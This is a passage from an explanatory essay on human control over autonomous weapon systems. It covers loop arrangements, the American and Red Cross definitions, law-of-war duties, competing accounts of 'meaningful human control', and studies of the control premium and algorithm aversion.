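# Human control over autonomous robots: obstacle to progress or necessary safeguard

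## What autonomous robots are and how people control them

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses, decides and acts on at least some tasks without a person directing each step. Ordinary machines such as an aircraft's autopilot and, to a small degree, a car's cruise control have this kind of autonomy. Armed forces use robots to scout, carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, clear mines and attack. Most of the debate over human control concerns autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated them.

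Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. Anews reported that in November 2026 the members gave their expert group two more years to work on an instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the American military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. It aims for a first operational capability by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

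### Autonomy by function

Jeffrey Caton, in a 2015 paper for the U.S. Army War College, treats autonomy as a relationship between a system and its operator rather than a property of the whole machine. That relationship can differ from one task to another and change during a mission. Caton's example is an aircraft that flies on autopilot while a person elsewhere operates its sensor. The Pentagon's rule was that an aircraft could not be both autonomous and under remote control. The rule does not fit this aircraft, because only the flying is autonomous.

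A useful way to describe a robot's autonomy is by the functions it performs without a person. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's survey *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) sorts these functions into mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability and monitoring of the system's own health. For weapons, selecting a target and applying force to it matter far more than the other functions, and specialists call these two the critical functions. A drone might steer itself through heavy jamming and still need an operator to pick the target and approve the attack. As Outlook India explains, resistance to jamming does not make such a drone an autonomous weapon.

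A mine, by contrast, cannot move or plan, but once someone lays it, it strikes whatever sets off its sensor without any further human decision. Autonomy therefore implies very little about intelligence. CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank, gave UN delegates the example of Deep Blue, a computer that played chess on its own without being self-aware.

The word "select" also has a narrow, mechanical meaning here. An autonomous weapon's sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar emissions, and the system compares the readings with a stored target profile, such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. A match triggers the attack. The profile describes a kind of object, so the person who activates the weapon usually does not know which particular object will match it.

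### The steps of a strike

American doctrine divides a strike on a target that emerges during operations into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. The Lightning Press' military reference guide *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)* also uses the term for non-lethal operations. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that forces would soon be able to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the earth's surface. The list grew out of that prediction, and "engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

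For questions of control the doctrinal list is a little awkward, because it packs several human decisions into the single word "target". A slightly different division separates them. Suppose a unit sends a drone against an enemy air-defence vehicle at the edge of a village:

1. **Find.** A sensor picks up a warm object about the size of a vehicle.
2. **Identify.** A person or a program classifies the object as an air-defence vehicle and not, say, a farm lorry.
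3. **Select.** Out of everything in view, this vehicle becomes the thing to attack.
4. **Approve.** Somebody with authority judges that the attack is lawful and worth making, and orders it.
5. **Attack.** The drone releases its weapon or dives at the vehicle.
6. **Assess.** The unit checks what it hit, what else it damaged and whether to strike again.

Under remote control, a person performs or directs each of these steps, perhaps with software that steadies the aircraft or highlights objects on a screen. The other arrangements leave more of the steps to the robot, and their usual names describe the person's position relative to a "loop" of decisions.

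| Arrangement | Find and identify | Select | Approve | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Person, with software help | Person | Person, each time | Person fires |
| Human in the loop | Machine or person | Machine may propose | Person, each time | Machine or person, after approval |
| Human on the loop | Machine | Machine | Person activates, then can veto | Machine, unless a person stops it |
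| Human out of the loop | Machine | Machine | Person, once, by activating | Machine |

The row for "on the loop" does not show how little time a supervisor may have to act. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, apply the label to weapons that have to fire faster than a person can react. The supervisor of such a weapon can stop further firing, according to Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think*, but that does not mean the supervisor can prevent the first shot.

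When a person is out of the loop, human approval comes earlier and is more general. As CNAS (2016) points out, people still program and launch the weapon. The machine then picks its own targets over a wide area, within the parameters they set. In the village example, a commander who launches such a weapon approves an attack on any vehicle that matches the profile, wherever in the area it is and whoever is standing next to it. The meaning of "out of the loop" also varies. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reserves the term for machines that people cannot intervene in, while others use it for any machine that operates without human involvement after activation.

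These labels are convenient, but they are not agreed legal categories, and they describe only a person's position in the process. An operator with two seconds and a blurred image is in the loop just as much as one with an hour and a legal adviser. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the idea suited simple, linear systems but is no longer useful for complex ones. One example is software that directs many drones at once. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from another Washington think tank, describes programs that combine sensor feeds, assign targets and could soon determine when to strike, and argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover them. If such a program picks the target and a person approves the launch of one drone, it is unclear which label applies to that person.

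### Three weapons compared

A remotely piloted drone is the easiest to classify because the pilot flies it, looks through its camera, chooses the target and attacks. All of this depends on a radio link, and CSIS notes that most of today's uncrewed systems fall or drift off course if jamming or terrain cuts the link. Some drones now depend on it less. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators picked the final groups of targets on their screens, but onboard software could adjust a drone's path after it lost the signal.

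A ship's automatic defence gun, which shoots down missiles just before they hit, has much more freedom in the critical functions but far fewer ways to go wrong. In automatic mode, it detects and selects targets and fires by itself, while a crew member supervises and can cancel or suspend the engagement. An incoming missile is always a military target, and navies can generally use the gun where no civilians are present. Few people find it alarming, although it is an autonomous weapon by both definitions discussed below.

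Loitering munitions are harder to classify because people control them in very different ways. These drones carry a warhead and can circle over an area before diving at a target. An operator did most of the flying in early versions of the American Switchblade 600 and gave up control only for the final dive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The Israeli Harpy, by contrast, could detect and attack radar emitters by itself in the early 1990s. The Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself under supervision, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target.

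Outsiders often cannot tell which form of control was in use. A 2021 UN report described the Turkish Kargu-2 drone being used in Libya against retreating forces without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly find, select and attack a target with no operator, but CSIS holds that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia has come closest.

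### The American and Red Cross definitions

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which sets Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 version had "human operator". Dropping "human" seems to change little, since the glossary defines an operator as a person.

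The directive also has a middle category, semi-autonomous weapons, which may track targets, rank them and home in on them, provided that they attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same words. In its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), they are weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The ICRC adds that these weapons strike when sensor readings match a general profile, so the user does not choose the specific target, time or place.

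Both definitions classify a weapon by its function, regardless of how sophisticated it is. Both also include weapons that a person supervises, although public debate often assumes that "autonomous" means nobody is watching. They differ on mines, which the ICRC counts as crude autonomous weapons and the American directive excludes from its scope. They may also differ on missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. The Pentagon classes these as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the intended targets will be in the seeker's view, so the classification depends partly on how people use the missile. The ICRC excludes weapons that only lock on to a target a person has already defined, but it has no intermediate category for unclear cases.

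Whether a person or software selected a target can depend on how narrowly "target" is defined. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Operators had directed it towards the station, and Ukrainian specialists who examined the wreckage think that software then picked out the propane tanks, though Russia has not confirmed this. If the station counts as the target, people selected it and the software refined the aim, but if the tanks do, the software selected them. Neither definition settles which description is right, and states have not agreed on a full common definition, though the CCW expert group agreed on basic elements of one in September 2026.

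### Three duties in the law of armed conflict

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. Three of its duties come up constantly:

- **Distinction.** Attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Soldiers who have surrendered, or whom wounds have left defenceless, are also off limits.
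- **Proportionality.** Do not launch an attack if the civilian harm you expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage you anticipate.
- **Precautions.** Take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

The air-defence vehicle in the village passes the test of distinction fairly easily because it is military by nature. A civilian lorry that soldiers have borrowed is a lawful target only while they are using it, and an hour later it may be carrying fleeing families. Proportionality depends on who is in the nearby houses when the weapon hits. Precautions might mean waiting until the street is empty.

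The ICRC insists that these duties bind people, who cannot delegate them to a machine. When activating an autonomous weapon, the commander has to judge every strike it might make in the area while it is active. Tim McFarland, a legal scholar quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, finds no rule of IHL that necessarily forbids some reliance on machines. The two positions are closer than they sound, since a person can rely on a machine for part of the work and still have to make the judgement.

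### The two claims

One claim is that human control is an obstacle because people's reluctance to give it up limits what robots can do. Just Security observes that the technical abilities of autonomous weapons often outpace people's comfort with using them fully, as the Altius illustrates. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates. The claim assumes both that robots would achieve more with less control and that reluctance is what holds them back. The second assumption is more doubtful, because Just Security also notes that restrictions on autonomy often reflect technical weaknesses, including vulnerability to hacking and unforeseen interactions with the surroundings.

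The other claim is that human control is a safeguard, and that using these robots is acceptable only if people keep it. The chair of the CCW expert group wrote in April 2026 that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed for the weapons' use and effects to comply with international law. Many states and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control" but disagree about what it means. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Horowitz (2025) stresses in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this policy does not require a human in the loop.

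Human control can slow progress in robotics and still be necessary to make the use of autonomous robots acceptable. A speed limit lengthens journeys, but that alone is no reason to abolish it. The two claims conflict only when someone concludes that control should be loosened because it has drawbacks, or that its drawbacks don't matter because it is necessary. Both claims could also be false, if robots are limited by engineering rather than by human control and supervisors prevent few errors in practice.

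The two camps may mean different things by control. Complaints about lost speed are mostly about a person having to approve each attack over a radio link. The expert group chair's list of measures includes a responsible chain of command, effects that people can anticipate, mission parameters that the system cannot significantly change, timely deactivation and a defined perimeter, but not approval of each attack. A ship's defence gun could meet every item on that list and still fire in time to stop a missile.

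## What "meaningful human control" requires

### Origins of the phrase

In March 2013 a British defence minister promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Two years earlier, the Ministry of Defence had written in a doctrine note that letting a drone fire on the basis of its own sensors would be only a "small technical step" and could be entirely legal. Article 36, a British group that campaigns for tighter controls on weapons, compared the two statements in *Killer Robots* (2013). It pointed out that people always set some parameters for a weapon's mission, so in a weak sense every weapon is under human control. The minister's promise therefore ruled out very little, and the group asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Kakko (2022), in *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept*,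 dates the phrase to 2014, but *Killer Robots* used it in April 2013.

The 2013 paper lists three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the effects the weapon will have there, the reason the system has proposed a particular object, and the aims of the mission. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Whoever assesses the information and carries out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several target objects, but control stops being meaningful if the weapon goes on to further attacks that each need fresh thought about the target and its surroundings.

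The definition of "attack" matters because the law of armed conflict requires commanders to judge each attack. If an army could count a week of strikes across a province as a single attack, a commander could approve them all with one decision while knowing very little about most of them. Article 36 (2016) feared that autonomous weapons would broaden the concept in this way. It argued that, for places of equal complexity, a larger area or longer period of operation makes the results harder to predict and so reduces control.

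The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on quickly. Governments first met to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in May 2014, and control over targeting and attack decisions was their main point of agreement, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*. Christof Heyns, who had called for a moratorium on the weapons in a report to the UN, told the Arms Control Association that the idea had attracted a lot of interest. An American official told the same outlet that it was too early to consider where the talks might lead.

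States that wanted a ban could use the phrase "meaningful human control" because requiring such control also prohibits weapons that lack it. Article 36's *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014* (2014) made that connection explicit. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) went further by describing fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets "without meaningful human control", which makes requiring control equivalent to banning them.

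States that preferred rules could accept the phrase too, because it left open which weapons would fail to meet it. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, give several reasons for its success. Diplomats could understand it without technical knowledge, and its "constructive ambiguity" helped to bridge their positions. It also replaced the hard question of where automation ends and autonomy begins with the easier one of how much control people should keep. A cautious state could treat the phrase as restating duties it already had, since Article 36's *Key issues for debate on autonomous weapons systems* describes human control as implicit in existing law. The drawback of the ambiguity was that states could agree on the phrase while disagreeing about who must exercise control, and when.

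### Informed decisions

One way to give the phrase content is to look at weapons that soldiers already use without controversy. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, did this. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide, and everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers. Soldiers who storm a room have fractions of a second, though the officer who sent them may have had hours. At least 30 countries had automatic defences against missiles, rockets or aircraft, whose crews do not approve each shot. Horowitz and Scharre think that people have meaningful control in all these cases, and they conclude that it has three components:

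1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information to ensure that what they are doing is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have had the training to control it effectively.

The second component does not require any single person to know everything. A pilot who bombs a planned target can rely on the lawyers and staff who approved it, and each of them answers for their own part. It also does not require anyone to be able to recall the weapon after launch.

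On both points Horowitz and Scharre were arguing against the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts. In 2014 the committee had asked for "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate and a means of quickly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that commanders have lacked a perfect view of the target since at least the catapult, and that nobody could call back a stone once it had left the sling. Armies have almost never met such a standard, so it can't be used to identify what is new about autonomy.

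This criticism of that wording seems right, but their own method has a weakness, because a definition that has to fit the weapons armies use today can't show that armies already have too little control over some of them. They also leave open whether control should lie with, for example, the commander who writes the rules of engagement, the officer who orders a particular attack or the engineers who design the weapon. Their think tank was cautious about the whole idea, and CNAS (2015) told UN delegates that it was not saying whether the CCW should adopt it.

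### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have long debated what control people need over their actions to be responsible for them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's view that a responsible person acts through a decision-making mechanism that responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone whose agoraphobia stops them from going out to help a person in the street fails the first test, and someone who acts under brainwashing fails the second. The paper treats a robot as part of the mechanism through which people act, and arrives at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

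The first condition is tracking, which means that the system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Suppose a commander relies on a system to detect children near a target. The system tracks them if, across a good range of situations, it would report children when they are present and would not report them when they are absent. It must also act on this information, so that the weapon does not attack when the commander has a reason to hold back.

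A good record is not enough to establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies very well but was relying on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The second condition is tracing. At least one of the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. An organisation can easily split these two kinds of understanding. The programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then meets the condition, even though everyone has acted in good faith,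 and the result is a responsibility gap.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. A commander can be responsible for an attack because of the earlier decision to release the weapon, just as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of the earlier choice to drink. The relevant reasons also need not be the operator's. An automated car should follow society's traffic laws even when its passenger would rather speed.

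On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, even a wicked commander can have meaningful control. They say that if an officer knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, and it does what the officer wants, both conditions are met and the officer is plainly guilty. They treat control as necessary for acceptable use, but not sufficient.

They thought the robots of 2018 could not respond to the considerations that the law requires. A robot that started attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment would therefore not be under meaningful human control. Later weapons might be, if armies used them only in the right kind of operation. People can also improve tracking by changing the surroundings. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it has its own lane.

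### Four common elements and a sliding scale

Practical proposals usually share four elements: trained people with the right information, the power and time to intervene, reliability established by testing, and accountability. Three of them closely match the requirements that Article 36 gave UN delegates in 2016. Those requirements were predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information, timely judgement with a chance to intervene, and a framework of accountability that includes the people who produce and maintain the weapon. Horowitz and Scharre proposed the training and testing.

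Each element comes in degrees, and the list doesn't specify how much is enough. Article 36 acknowledges this with an example. A commander might reasonably send a weapon against a group of fighting vehicles in a small, familiar area. If the same vehicles are spread over a wider area, the commander knows less about what is around each one. At some point a legal judgement about the attack becomes unreasonable, but neither the list nor existing law specifies where.

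Amoroso and Tamburrini think it is a mistake to look for one threshold that fits every weapon. In their view people have to fill three roles whatever the weapon is. They must be able to catch errors that the machine's own safety systems would miss, they must be in a position to bear criminal responsibility, and decisions about human life must be theirs. How much control this takes depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. A defensive gun that shoots at incoming shells needs less control than a weapon that attacks people, and loitering, learning and swarming are all reasons for more. They describe five levels:

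| Level | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out the attack | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Suggests several targets | Chooses among them |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve it before the attack |
| 4 | Selects and attacks | Supervises and can override |
| 5 | Selects and attacks | Nothing further after activation |

Levels 1 and 2 are the default. States could agree on exceptions, which Amoroso and Tamburrini call bridge rules and write in "if–then" form. If a weapon defends only against objects such as missiles and operates in a sufficiently structured setting, supervision with a veto is enough. Level 3 could be acceptable for planned strikes, or for weapons that attack people in places without civilians, such as the high seas. Level 5 is unacceptable unless the limits on space and time are so tight that the choice of target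 still reliably traces back to a person.

They read that escape clause strictly. The British Brimstone missile can search for targets inside a "kill box" that an operator has drawn. They call it a borderline case but leave it off the list of candidate exceptions. They add that an earlier Brimstone, which worked only in this autonomous mode, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force had the missiles modified so that a person could select the target with a laser.

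### Three cases

Three cases make the differences easier to see. In the first, a person in a closed room presses "approve" whenever a light comes on, and a weapon fires. The second is a landmine that explodes under pressure. In the third, a crew sends a loitering munition to search one small field for armoured vehicles and sets it to disarm itself after ten minutes. None of these writers judged all three cases, so most of the verdicts below are inferences from their definitions.

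| Account | "Approve" on a light | Landmine | Ten-minute loitering munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | No | Depends on what is known about who will pass | Yes, if the crew knows the field and the weapon |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No, unless others in the chain meet both conditions | Traces to a person, but rarely tracks | Depends on what else could enter the field |
| Four common elements | No | No, because nobody can step in | Probably |
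| Amoroso and Tamburrini | No | No | Not by default |

Everyone rejects the idea that pressing a button whenever a light comes on is meaningful human control, but for different reasons. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) used a version of the case in which the person acts and lacks only information. The arrangement looks like level 3 on the five-level scale, where a human approves every attack. But it doesn't meet two further requirements set by Amoroso and Tamburrini, that the machine explain intelligibly why it proposes a target and that operators learn the machine's limits in training.

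For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the person at the button contributes nothing to meaningful human control. The weapon could still be under such control if a commander elsewhere understood the system thoroughly and had set it up so that the light comes on only when there is good reason to fire. Their account covers the whole arrangement of people and machines, while the other accounts mainly concern the people who use the weapon.

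Tracing is easy for a landmine, because whoever lays it knows exactly what it does and can expect to be blamed if it harms the wrong person. Tracking usually fails, because the mine would explode under a child as readily as under a soldier, and would still explode after a ceasefire. A fence might help, as the separate lane does for the car. A guarded minefield in front of a military position could meet Horowitz and Scharre's criteria, but a mine on a village path could not. Time is the main problem in either place, because the mine covers a tiny and precisely known area but the information that justified laying it gets older every month.

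The loitering munition is the hard case. Article 36 discussed a similar weapon, an artillery shell that searches a preset area for the heat of a vehicle's engine and attacks the first match. It held that if the area is small and fixed and the time is short, a commander should be expected to know what else the shell might hit. It also warned that a tractor, lorry or school bus could match the heat profile.

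Suppose a bus turns into the field in the seventh minute. If the crew had good grounds to expect no traffic, its decision was informed, and Horowitz and Scharre's components would still hold. But the munition would attack the bus, so it fails to track the fact that matters most. Only a field that no bus can reach would satisfy both accounts. Amoroso and Tamburrini are stricter still. Ten minutes is far less than the nine hours the new-generation Harpy can search, but the munition is at level 5 and it loiters, and they count loitering against a weapon. They would not list even Brimstone, which doesn't loiter, as an exception.

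Much of this disagreement is about whether a judgement made before release can replace one made at the moment of attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini borrow a test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. Commanders control an outcome if they can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen without that order. Commanders therefore need to be confident that the actual battlefield resembles the one they had in mind. They can stay confident of this for hours in an empty desert, but maybe for less than ten minutes in a town.

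The rest of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Horowitz and Scharre would let the commander decide whether the information is sufficient. Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid the attack unless states had already agreed to allow that kind of weapon in that kind of place.

### The vagueness objection

Careful writers can't agree about even one munition over one field, so "meaningful human control" may be too vague to guide anybody. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition the phrase could become "an empty platitude". Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, thinks the word "meaningful" is a major reason more than a dozen years of talks have produced so little. Supporters of a ban take it to imply a hand on the trigger, while others would count an engineer who wrote part of the targeting code years earlier.

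Holland Michel's second complaint seems stronger. The measures under discussion at the UN give people the means of control, such as a way to intervene and a chain of command, but don't require anyone to use them continuously, so an operator could have a kill switch and never use it.

The proposed remedy is "mindful" human control, in which the user is present, conscious and undistracted. Such a user thinks about the wider situation and notices when tiredness, stress or prejudice may be affecting their judgement. Designers can encourage this, for instance with an interface that accepts approval of an attack only after the user has checked other sources for civilians near the target. After an incident, investigators could ask whether the user paid attention and whether they uncritically trusted or dismissed the machine.

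"Mindful" prompts these good questions more directly than "meaningful" does, but it doesn't seem more precise. Holland Michel calls it measurable without saying how to measure it, and the proposed test for investigators, "a reasonable standard of mindfulness", is as open to interpretation as the standard it would replace. The proposal also concentrates on the user's state of mind, but a perfectly attentive operator with a bad sensor and no information about the target is still badly placed to control anything. And if it is "impossible to rush a mindful act", a ship's defence gun can satisfy the principle only through decisions that its crew made before the missile appeared, which raises the same question about earlier judgements as the loitering munition did. Holland Michel concedes that it may be too late to change the vocabulary, but offers mindfulness as at least a yardstick for judging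 whether control is meaningful.

Article 36 had already answered part of the objection in 2016. It said that critics of the word "meaningful" were missing the point, because "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states spelled out what kind of control they wanted. The phrase was meant to get states to start doing that. This was a fair defence when the phrase was in its third year, but it is less convincing now that the phrase is in its fourteenth.

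One clear version of the demand requires direct human control over each individual attack. Wood (2026), in *Ethics and Information Technology*, calls this requirement a "ban in disguise" and argues that it is untenable because it would forbid uncontroversial missile defences such as a ship's gun. It might also forbid older weapons that scatter several warheads over an area, if each strike counts as an attack.

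That argument works well against anyone who wants a person to approve every strike. It works less well against Article 36, the group that coined the phrase "meaningful human control". In 2013 Article 36 wrote that one attack may include several target objects, and its discussion of sensor-fused shells treated limits on area and time as forms of control. In Wood's view, which is fairly close to this, commanders control a weapon by choosing its hardware, where and when it is used, and the features it must detect before it strikes. If an anti-tank weapon can't tell a tank from a bulldozer, they can keep it away from farmland or release it at night, when farmers are at home. Wood's test is whether the weapon extends a person's will. An anti-tank landmine can pass that test and be under meaningful control, but a person who approves whatever a computer recommends is no longer exercising their own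 will.

Wood also rejects the tracking condition. A thermostat doesn't respond when a sick colleague is visiting and needs a warmer room, but its owner still controls it, and an owner who forgets to turn it up is careless. Likewise, a person who fires blindly into the air controls the gun and uses it criminally. Control in this sense is much less useful as a safeguard, though it fits how people naturally use the word. If gross negligence is compatible with meaningful human control, the requirement no longer separates acceptable uses from unacceptable ones, and other rules have to do that. Wood accepts something close to this and suggests that control may serve only as a minimum condition. Operators must also be competent enough to foresee roughly what the weapon will do, a requirement similar to Horowitz and Scharre's.

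"Meaningful human control" has several incompatible readings, but that alone doesn't make it useless as law. Negligence law requires drivers and doctors to take "reasonable" care, though nobody could list in advance everything that involves. The duty of proportionality is similar. Article 36 notes that no one can say exactly where civilian harm becomes "excessive", so commanders have to make a moral judgement. An open standard can also apply to machines nobody had thought of when it was written. But it needs some clear cases to anchor it. For example, a person who just presses "approve" when a light comes on does not have meaningful control.

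The analogy with "reasonable care" is imperfect because courts have worked out what that standard means through a great many public decisions, while decisions about weapons are mostly secret. In 2013 Article 36 complained that Britain did not publish its legal reviews of new weapons and kept its rules of engagement confidential. Without public cases, an open standard could remain undefined for a very long time, and each army would interpret it for itself.

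More specific tests would help with this. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook proposes that reviewers assess time, geography and discernment when deciding whether a system complies. Amoroso and Tamburrini's bridge rules would go further by requiring states to notify one another of each exception they want and give their legal and ethical reasons for it. Others have proposed replacing the phrase with "meaningful human command", or certifying weapons before use, to make the standard easier to apply.

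## Whether human reluctance holds autonomous robots back

### The argument in four premises

Complaints about human control often arrive as conclusions, with the steps left out. RUSI, a British defence think tank, holds that too many people still do military tasks that technology can do "better and faster". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, write that the demand for meaningful human control hinders military advantage, and they propose a looser standard. To get from there to the conclusion that people should let go, an argument needs four premises:

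1. Robots can do the task without a person.
2. People insist on control anyway.
3. Their insistence, and not something else, limits what armed forces and companies build or use.
4. The loss outweighs whatever the control protects.

Whether the losses from human control outweigh the protection it provides depends on how much is lost and how many errors supervisors catch. We can ask whether human reluctance is the main constraint on autonomous robots without settling either question.

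The premises also have to be true of the same task. Robots can fly a route alone, people insist on deciding whom to kill, and armies have been slow to field driverless lorries. Each fact supports one premise, but together they don't prove the conclusion, because they concern three different tasks.

Robots can do a growing number of tasks on their own. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (Cummings, 2017) ranks tasks by how much uncertainty they involve. Holding an aircraft steady is easy to automate because it is a skill with constant feedback. Planning a route mostly means following rules. Deciding to ditch an airliner in the Hudson River after both engines have failed takes judgement because no rule quite fits the situation. Drones were also easier to automate than cars because the sky has few obstacles, while streets are full of unpredictable people.

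In 2017 Cummings thought that a drone could hit a fixed target on a military base by itself, but could not tell whether its weapon would kill one particular person and no bystanders. Some of the supporting evidence, such as an image classifier that was right 15.8% of the time across 22,000 categories, is badly out of date because machine vision has improved enormously since. The ranking of targets by difficulty has held up better, as radar emitters and incoming missiles are still much easier targets for a machine than one person in a crowd.

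Saying that a robot "can" do a task may mean that it usually succeeds or that people have good grounds to rely on it. Much of what looks like reluctance is a dispute about which of these is true of a particular robot. In August 2010, US Navy operators lost contact with a Fire Scout, an unarmed robotic helicopter, over Maryland. They had programmed it to return to its launch point if this happened, which anyone would have assumed it could do alone. It flew towards Washington instead, and the military readied fighter jets to intercept it before the operators regained control half an hour later, according to Popular Science's *The Terminator Scenario*.

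### Four kinds of reluctance

People who hold on to control may have quite different motives, and it takes different things to change their minds.

| Kind of reluctance | Example | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal dislike of delegating | A driver who would not let any car steer, however safe | Perhaps a small say in the outcome |
| Professional culture | A squadron that sees uncrewed aircraft as a threat to pilots' standing | New career paths, or orders from above |
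| Caution about an unproven machine | A commander who wants test results from similar terrain | The test results |
| Legal or moral objection | A lawyer who thinks that only a person may decide to kill | A change in the law or a better argument, but not better performance |

Only the dislike of delegating and the professional culture are clearly attitudes. Caution and moral objection are reasons, which may be good or bad, and anyone who wants to overcome them has to answer them. Using one word for all four hides the difference between a commander who is waiting for test data and one who dislikes computers.

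In practice the motives are hard to separate. Morning Consult (2026), a polling company, surveyed 1,976 American adults while the Pentagon was in a public dispute with the AI company Anthropic. It found that 79% wanted a human always to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, with nearly equal support among Democrats and Republicans. In the same poll, 75% thought that AI was not yet reliable enough, so at least 54% must have given both answers. Presumably only some of those people would drop their demand for a human decision if the machines improved, but we can't tell from these two percentages how many.

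### The price of staying in charge

The best evidence that people value control for its own sake comes from an experiment without any machines. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. They also asked participants how likely each person was to be right, and used those estimates to work out which bet would earn each participant more money.

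People who cared only about money would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the decisions, but participants did so in 64.9%. Overconfidence can't explain this gap, because the 56.4% is calculated from participants' own beliefs, however inflated. The average participant was willing to sacrifice between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control. A 2012 draft of *The Control Premium* found that participants were 20% more likely to choose control than people who cared only about money and also had accurate beliefs would have been. Overconfidence explained some of that difference, but 34% of it could be explained only by a taste for control.

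People do dislike delegating, but they would give up only a fairly modest amount of their winnings to avoid it. If something similar holds for machines, people would turn down a robot that was slightly better than they were and accept one that was far better. The result may not carry over to robots, because the alternative in the experiment was another person, the task was a quiz, and the participants were risking only their own winnings.

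### Algorithm aversion, and a cheap way round it

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested people against a statistical model in five experiments with more than 2,300 participants. In the first, people played an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done on their course. Some made 15 practice predictions and saw the results, some watched the model make 15, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

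The model was more accurate than people in every experiment. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger in the student task and nearly twice as large in the task of ranking American states by number of air passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it, and this was broadly true even of those who had seen it outperform them. Seeing the model make mistakes lowered confidence in it in all four experiments that varied what people saw, but seeing a person make larger mistakes lowered confidence in that person in only one of them.

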